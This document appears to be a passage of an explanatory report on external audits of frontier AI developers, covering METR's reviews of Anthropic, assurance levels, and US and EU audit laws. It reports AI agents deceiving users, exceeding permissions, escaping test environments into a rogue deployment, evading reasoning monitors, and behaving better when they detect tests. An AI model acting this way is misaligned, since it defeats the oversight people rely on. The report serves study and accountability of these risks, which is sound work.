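The main complaint about these schemes is that a company can have a certified management system and still have a model that is easy to manipulate. Suppose the filter's maker learns that its product misses most prohibited requests in Polish. It records the risk, names an owner, decides that too few customers write in Polish to justify an immediate repair, and sets a review for next year. If these steps follow the company's own approved criteria, it may still satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without making the retailer's Polish-speaking customers any safer.

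Defenders reply that these schemes are meant to show disciplined processes. IEC presents the standard as a structured way to manage AI's risks and opportunities, and doesn't promise that a model will resist attack. A good process can also remain useful after a test result is out of date. A supplier that retests every release, tells customers about failures and repairs them quickly may be a better choice than one whose filter once scored slightly higher but hasn't been tested since.

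The reply is a sound defence of the schemes, but it doesn't excuse suppliers who answer a question about their product with a certificate. If the retailer asks how often the filter fails and the salesperson sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the retailer should ask again. Buyers need both kinds of evidence. Schellman makes a similar case when it promotes AIUC-1 as a technical complement to ISO/IEC 42001, though it earns money from both.

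Buyers would also like to know whether certified companies have fewer incidents. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could mislead in either direction. Companies that seek certificates may already have better security staff, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. They may also be larger, attract more attacks and notice more of them, which would make it look less effective. A better study would follow similar companies that gained certificates at different times. It would count insurance claims or incidents discovered by outsiders, because a company with poor monitoring may have few incidents to report. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old and AIUC-1 is newer, so there has been little time to collect this data. A supplier who says its certificate lowers the risk of an incident should be able to show the retailer such a study.

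## How far have outsiders been able to check frontier developers?

Since 2025, a few outside researchers have checked frontier developers more closely than a SOC 2 auditor, who rarely sends a prompt to a model. They have tested unreleased models, read internal documents and sometimes worked in the companies' offices. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, has done much of this work. None of it covers everything a developer does, and no outsider has had enough access to rule out that a developer was hiding something.

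### Why audit the company as well as the model?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out what a thorough outside audit would involve. They start from the problem that an audit can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the company that made it. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while the company also runs internal models with fewer safeguards.
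- The auditor tests one set-up, and the company then relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Each part is safe by itself but the combination isn't. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many small steps.
- The company defends its public service well and its stored model weights badly.

OpenAI's July incident illustrates the first error, because an audit of its released products would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

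Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and software, computing hardware, and decision-making together. The audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates, also from January 2026, assume investment in the necessary methods.

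| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they would miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, used from outside with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in written policies | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any concealment | Now |
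| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; full safety cases, sample logs and decision records; staff in several departments | Careless safety work; test results picked because they look good; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
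| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that some professions would not count AAL-1 as an audit. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a conclusion provides little information about the company's other systems and goes out of date quickly.

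Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read the answers will miss failures. Auditors are more likely to find those failures if they can study or modify the model's internals, and they know better where to look if they can read the developer's code and documents. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could still only send prompts and read the answers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

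### Why it takes a higher level to detect deception

An AAL-2 auditor checks a good deal directly, for example by rerunning some of the company's own tests. But she still chooses her sample from the systems she knows about, and a dishonest company can hide one from her. The retailer's auditor had a similar problem with the unlogged credentials, although nobody there was trying to deceive her.

A large training run is hard to hide completely because it occupies so many chips. AAL-3 therefore includes compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company has with the work it has declared. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If its declared work accounts for 66 million, the remaining 6 million would be enough to run 10,000 chips for 25 days. The auditors then need to find out whether the chips were idle, the records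 are poor, or there is a model they haven't been told about.

This works only if the records are genuine, which AAL-3 auditors largely assume. AAL-4 auditors don't assume it, so they test the chips themselves and make unannounced visits. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, where each country would expect the other to look for ways to cheat.

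Lower levels are still useful because many failures are honest mistakes. For example, an AAL-2 audit that included Anthropic's test environments could have discovered that they had an open internet connection. However, someone who suspects a developer of lying should get little reassurance from AAL-1 or AAL-2.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work took about ten weeks, and a small team read the full report, an internal critique of it, sample data from Anthropic's tests, and evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger threshold.

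METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. A model penalised this way might keep the intentions but stop writing about them. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

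A follow-up question led to the correction of an important mistake, but only because Anthropic investigated it honestly. METR planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals with almost no deliberation, without writing anything that a monitor could catch.

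In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

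At the time, nobody at METR or Anthropic knew about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and did not happen in public use, so METR's conclusion may well have been right. But "no major incidents" is good evidence only when somebody has searched thoroughly for them.

Both reviews belong at AAL-1. METR had some of the material that AAL-2 requires, such as an unredacted risk argument, but it studied particular models and relied heavily on what Anthropic told it.

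### The section that did not support its conclusion

METR's next review, in May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Such automation could speed up dangerous research, including research on AI itself, beyond people's ability to respond. Opus 4.6 had mastered most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

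METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent and someone who thought it was 1 percent would have ticked the same box.
- The wording presented the survey partly as a way to rule out the higher threshold, and introduced the table with the crucial question by mentioning abilities "we don't expect to see".
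- Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with those five. Questioning only the people with worrying answers can reduce the number of such answers but can't increase it.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also thought Anthropic had set the wrong threshold by considering only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up enormously.

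METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It is useful for an auditor to assess the method separately from the conclusion, because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may get the next one wrong. The evidence from public use was also unavailable before the model's release, when an outside review would be most useful.

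Anthropic saw a list of METR's disagreements in March and a draft of the review in April. METR expected Anthropic to respond by stating that one employee never answered the question and by adding the word "modest" to the public report's description of the software improvements. METR therefore wrote an updated review that dropped those two criticisms but kept the main criticisms of the survey. It published both versions and told readers to refer to the original, which assessed what Anthropic had first published. If METR had published only the updated version, readers could easily have overlooked Anthropic's original error.

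Anthropic removed nothing from the reviews, but it had the right to veto their publication. It allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

This review also belongs at AAL-1 and covered less than the earlier ones. METR examined one section of a report and did not run the survey again. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

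### Four companies in one report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, studied risk inside companies instead of the release of one model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the main concern was a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents keeps running without human knowledge or permission.

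METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge what the agents could do. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. METR judged what they might try to do by collecting incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the total at 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and found new weaknesses, as did the pilot review at OpenAI.

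METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. Agents given hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

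OpenAI's July incident showed how much METR's reassuring findings depended on the companies monitoring their agents, though it differed slightly from the scenario METR had studied because OpenAI had started the agents itself. An agent may be unable to hide from an active investigation, but nobody at OpenAI was running the relevant monitors.

METR also had to take some important facts on trust. It argued that monitoring would probably work, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained models to produce reasoning that looks readable. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, says METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public report, which is more than 300 pages long. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's collection of posts about the project, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

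The exercise belongs between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR studied four companies' internal models, which helps to avoid judging a developer by its best-known product, and placed a researcher inside Anthropic. But METR looked mainly at one kind of risk, and an audit of that risk would not show whether a foreign state could steal the weights. METR also relied more on the companies' word about how they had trained their models than an AAL-2 auditor would. It planned a second round within months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

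### Investigating the incidents

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the July attack while its own investigation was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide more complete data after they had pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, far too many to read in the time, so they used AI tools for much of the analysis, though the tools were often unreliable.

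OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the agents' first escapes in May. It also excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore explain how the agents had behaved but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier, which is one of the first questions an auditor of the company would ask.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so they had to paraphrase others. In return, OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. The published report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

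METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

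METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run AI models, an amount within Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. The investigation fits AAL-1 best. Full transcripts are better evidence than AAL-1 requires, but six days of work within limits set by OpenAI are too little for AAL-2.

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced a longer inquiry into its own four incidents. It said METR would have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, which both sides could extend, and Anthropic intended to give METR as much time as it thought necessary. Access to transcripts from other periods lets investigators look for attacks that the company has missed.

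In July, METR had called for investigators to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. Anthropic's summary of the agreement mentions neither, though "wide-ranging" access could include both. The summary also doesn't mention what Anthropic may redact. In early December, METR's home page listed no findings from this inquiry. The terms could support AAL-2 for the questions METR investigates, but without a published report the public can't tell whether METR got the access it asked for.

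### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

METR did complete a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It received internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but found that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

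METR based the estimate on well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR had already warned in its May review that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

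METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This is probably the clearest case for outside access in METR's work, because nobody could have found the understatement by reading what Anthropic had published.

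On this one question, the study comes close to AAL-2 because METR spent nearly three months comparing company statements with internal evidence. But it wasn't an audit of Anthropic's safeguards, and METR depended on Anthropic for complete data.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that both institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. Some work with government institutes has tried deeper access, including to models' reasoning and to internal documents.

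Government tests are closest to AAL-1, because they mostly examine one model and its safeguards at one time. A government institute may find a way past a model's refusals and confirm that the developer has blocked it, without learning whether the developer secures the weights or runs its monitors every night. Governments also struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision to relying mainly on government testers.

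OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. This solves the shortage of expertise, but it means the assessor is a direct competitor. None of the completed exercises came close to AAL-3, which would require years of continuous access and the authority to examine anything in the company.

### Secrets and access

The developers' worry about secrets is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues say thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and an evaluator that works with several competitors is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Later, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

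METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive work, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This restriction protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake. For the October 2025 review, METR later got permission to show the material to the rest of its core staff.

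Developers have safer ways to give auditors access than sending them files. Auditors can work in the developer's offices on its monitored laptops, as teams do when one company considers buying another. They can also use software that lets them test a model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing their tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, though only on small systems that were not in real use.

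Developers could have given METR much of what it lacked without releasing any model weights. METR could have learned a lot from more staff interviews in 2025, the conversations behind the changed survey answers, and records of OpenAI's response to the May escapes. Some of this information would have been embarrassing to share, but little of it would have helped a competitor build a better model, so protecting secrets is a weak reason to withhold it.

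The argument for secrecy is stronger when the information would show others how to speed up AI research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that heavy redactions made METR's November report harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what caused the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" and increase the risks that worried METR.

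McCandlish's argument supports keeping some details out of the public report, but not keeping them from METR, which had already seen much of the data. A company can let a reviewer see everything relevant and publish much less, provided the reviewer can tell readers whether the missing parts affect the conclusions. METR did this in October 2025, when it confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions and that they were reasonable on balance. The board and, in some cases, a regulator can receive the full version.

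A veto over the whole review is harder to defend, because once a company can remove its secrets line by line, a veto mainly lets it suppress criticism. Control over the scope can have a similar effect, because a reviewer can't criticise what it was never allowed to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. To do that, auditors need the right to publish what they asked for and what the company refused.

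## Which audits do laws and the White House accord call for?

METR examined Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation and on terms they had agreed to. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first US state to do so. Six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, though no law requires it. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, but don't require audits. The EU can order its own evaluations, and its voluntary code asks for outside testers, with some exceptions.

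### The accord's four layers

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which is one page long. In it, the signatories agree that each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

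| Layer | What the company should do | Nearest part of the three-lines model | What it could have done before OpenAI's July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | First line | Run the monitors that read models' reasoning during the cybersecurity tests |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls and monitoring work, and that staff fix any problems | Second line, third line or a mixture | Notice that nobody was running those monitors |
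| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Outside the three lines | Try to reach the internet through the package service |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these people, and ensure that staff fix any problems | The board | Ask how agents had reached the internet in May |

The second layer is the hardest to classify. The signatories seem to have meant internal audit, because they want the board committee to hear from "the internal and external auditors". But they also make the internal team responsible for getting problems fixed, which is management's job.

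The accord also doesn't require the internal team to be independent of management, the way internal audit is. A company could satisfy the second layer as written by moving three engineers out of its monitoring group, asking them to check their former colleagues' work, and letting the head of safety set their pay.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers research prototypes like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. No layer explicitly includes theft of model weights, though a company could add it.

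### The December dates

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
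- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

The December list includes SpaceX instead of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord has similar wording, and Infosecurity Magazine links it to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

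These commitments are all voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and still have no report a year later.

The timing is also awkward, because an external audit needs stated criteria and the companies will hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. The auditors also can't judge operating effectiveness until controls have been running for a while. If a company starts a new control on 31 January and the auditors want three months of records, they can't reach a conclusion until May.

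### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass this threshold in about four months. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The retailer has no such duties, whatever its revenue, because it rents its model.

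California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, manages the risks of using its models internally, and uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by reporting that.

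The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. None of the break-ins in 2026 came close to that. A company could argue that its framework needs to cover isolating a test environment only if an escape could plausibly cause that much harm. The accord has no such threshold, so as written it covers smaller intrusions that the state laws may miss.

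SB 53 gets its force from requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. If a company's framework promised an annual outside audit, the company would have to arrange one. But the same duty gives its lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework, which may help explain wording such as OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts.

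Without an audit, the attorney general has to learn about violations in other ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects safety staff who report violations or serious dangers. These reports help when someone already knows that a control has failed. But before July 2026, nobody at Anthropic knew that some of its test environments were open to the internet, so no employee could have reported it.

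New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators adopted California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million.

New York's final AI safety Act doesn't require third-party audits, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Another New York bill would have outside verifiers check whether large developers follow their frameworks, but the text posted on the State Senate website shows it only at the committee stage.

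### What the Illinois auditor must examine

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as broadly similar to the California and New York laws except for its audit requirement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference. Legislators delayed the start of audits from 2027 to 2028 before passing the bill.

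Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The audit firm must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

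The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking, which protects its secrets but makes it harder for the auditor to keep evidence.

The auditor examines compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks sent to the state, and the ban on misleading statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so the required audit doesn't directly cover it, but the auditor would still check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

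The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have enough power to do the job.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that engineers will check every test environment for an open internet connection before a model starts. The auditor lists the year's 400 test runs and finds records of the check for 340. She reports the other 60 as a deviation, includes the company's explanation, and recommends that software block any run without a record. If the framework had not promised the check, she would have had no deviation to report. She might still have called the controls weak, but the company could have complied with the Act while leaving every connection open.

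Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. The company can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. It has no right to veto the whole report, whereas Anthropic had that right over METR's reviews. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask to see the report, though the company may redact their copy too.

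The Act doesn't set a date for finishing the audit either. If the first auditors examine the whole of 2028, the public won't see their findings until 2029.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so a company could save money by skipping the audit and paying the first fine. Bad publicity and the higher fines for repeat violations will probably do more than the first fine to persuade a company to get audited.

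Congress may also add rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members had proposed three major bills by early December 2026, each of which would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none is law. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires outside audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

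### The EU's rules and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for providers. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

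The Act doesn't require a regular external audit, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Those experts would work for the regulator, whereas in Illinois and under the accord, companies choose and pay their auditors.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

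The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they meet the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, although it later joined the White House accord. The safety and security chapter covers three matters that an auditor would recognise:

- **Security.** Companies must protect their models against at least outside attackers who don't work for a state and disloyal insiders. This is roughly RAND's SL3.
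- **Internal checks.** Someone, such as the head of internal audit, must assure the board that the company's handling of systemic risk is adequate. At least once a year, the company also reviews whether its framework is good enough and whether staff have followed it.
- **External evaluators.** Qualified independent outsiders must test the model for systemic risks. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search.

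That last exception could be used often, because qualified evaluators are scarce. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search for evaluators. Even when evaluators take part, their job is to test the model, not the company's other controls.

Companies that sign send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may see less than under the Illinois law.

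| Rule | Whom it covers | Must controls exist? | Must the company disclose them? | Who audits them? | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Promised | It promised a roadmap, but not to publish audit reports | An internal team and an external auditor, both promised | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | None |
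| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | Nobody | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | Nobody | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Yes | Yes, including a redacted audit report | An independent auditor, hired by the company each year | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
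| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes | Mostly to the regulator | No regular audit; the Commission or its experts can evaluate a model | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Yes | To the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions; someone inside assures the board | August 2025 | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |

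### Should audits be compulsory?

Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for voluntary audits in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono says that the accord is flexible, that each company can choose its own auditor, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke its promises. Trump also prefers that companies police themselves, and called the accord "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step.

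The voluntary route is also faster. If the six companies keep to their dates, they will have hired auditors three months after signing the accord. Illinois will not require developers to hire an auditor until about 18 months after the governor's signature, and AI developers can change a great deal in that time.

The argument about the FTC is weaker, because it's hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies "believe" each of them "should" have the four layers. They use "will" only for holding regular meetings. However, the accord ends by stating more firmly that the companies are committed to the controls and audits, and the December promises are more specific. If a company announced that it had hired an auditor and hadn't, the FTC would have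 a clearer case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that agreed the dates, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He would therefore have to decide whether to act against companies he had just negotiated with.

Martin used to help run the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the terms of its agreements with companies to reduce those risks must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Martin thinks the accord contains sensible ideas but leaves others to create those conditions. He expects companies to move staff and computing power into safety only when they lose more from failures than they gain by racing ahead, and a voluntary promise doesn't change that.

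Some members of Congress also want legal backing. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed one of the federal bills, said the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. In the accord, the companies accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines.

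Martin's argument is stronger when an audit goes badly. In January, all six companies will have good reason to show that they have hired an auditor, because the White House and the press will be watching. But if an auditor finds a serious flaw two weeks before a launch, the company could keep the report private or narrow the next audit under the accord. National Law Review notes that the accord neither defines an auditor's independence nor requires publication. In Illinois, the company would have to publish at least a redacted version of the report, though perhaps long after the launch.

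Compulsory audits also have drawbacks. Detailed technical rules go out of date, and a company that faces fines for breaking its framework may write a vaguer one. National Law Review suggests the law could require controls, independent testing and board oversight while leaving most technical details to companies and evaluators. Illinois comes close to this, but it lets companies decide how much to promise in their frameworks. Requiring a few specific commitments would help, such as checking every test environment for an internet connection before a model starts.

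The six companies could voluntarily adopt the better parts of the Illinois law in the contracts they sign in December. Those contracts could give the auditor access to unredacted documents, set a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and commit the company to publishing the findings within 30 days. They could also set a deadline for the auditor to finish, which neither the accord nor the Illinois law does.

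## Why do audits fail, and what makes auditors more reliable?

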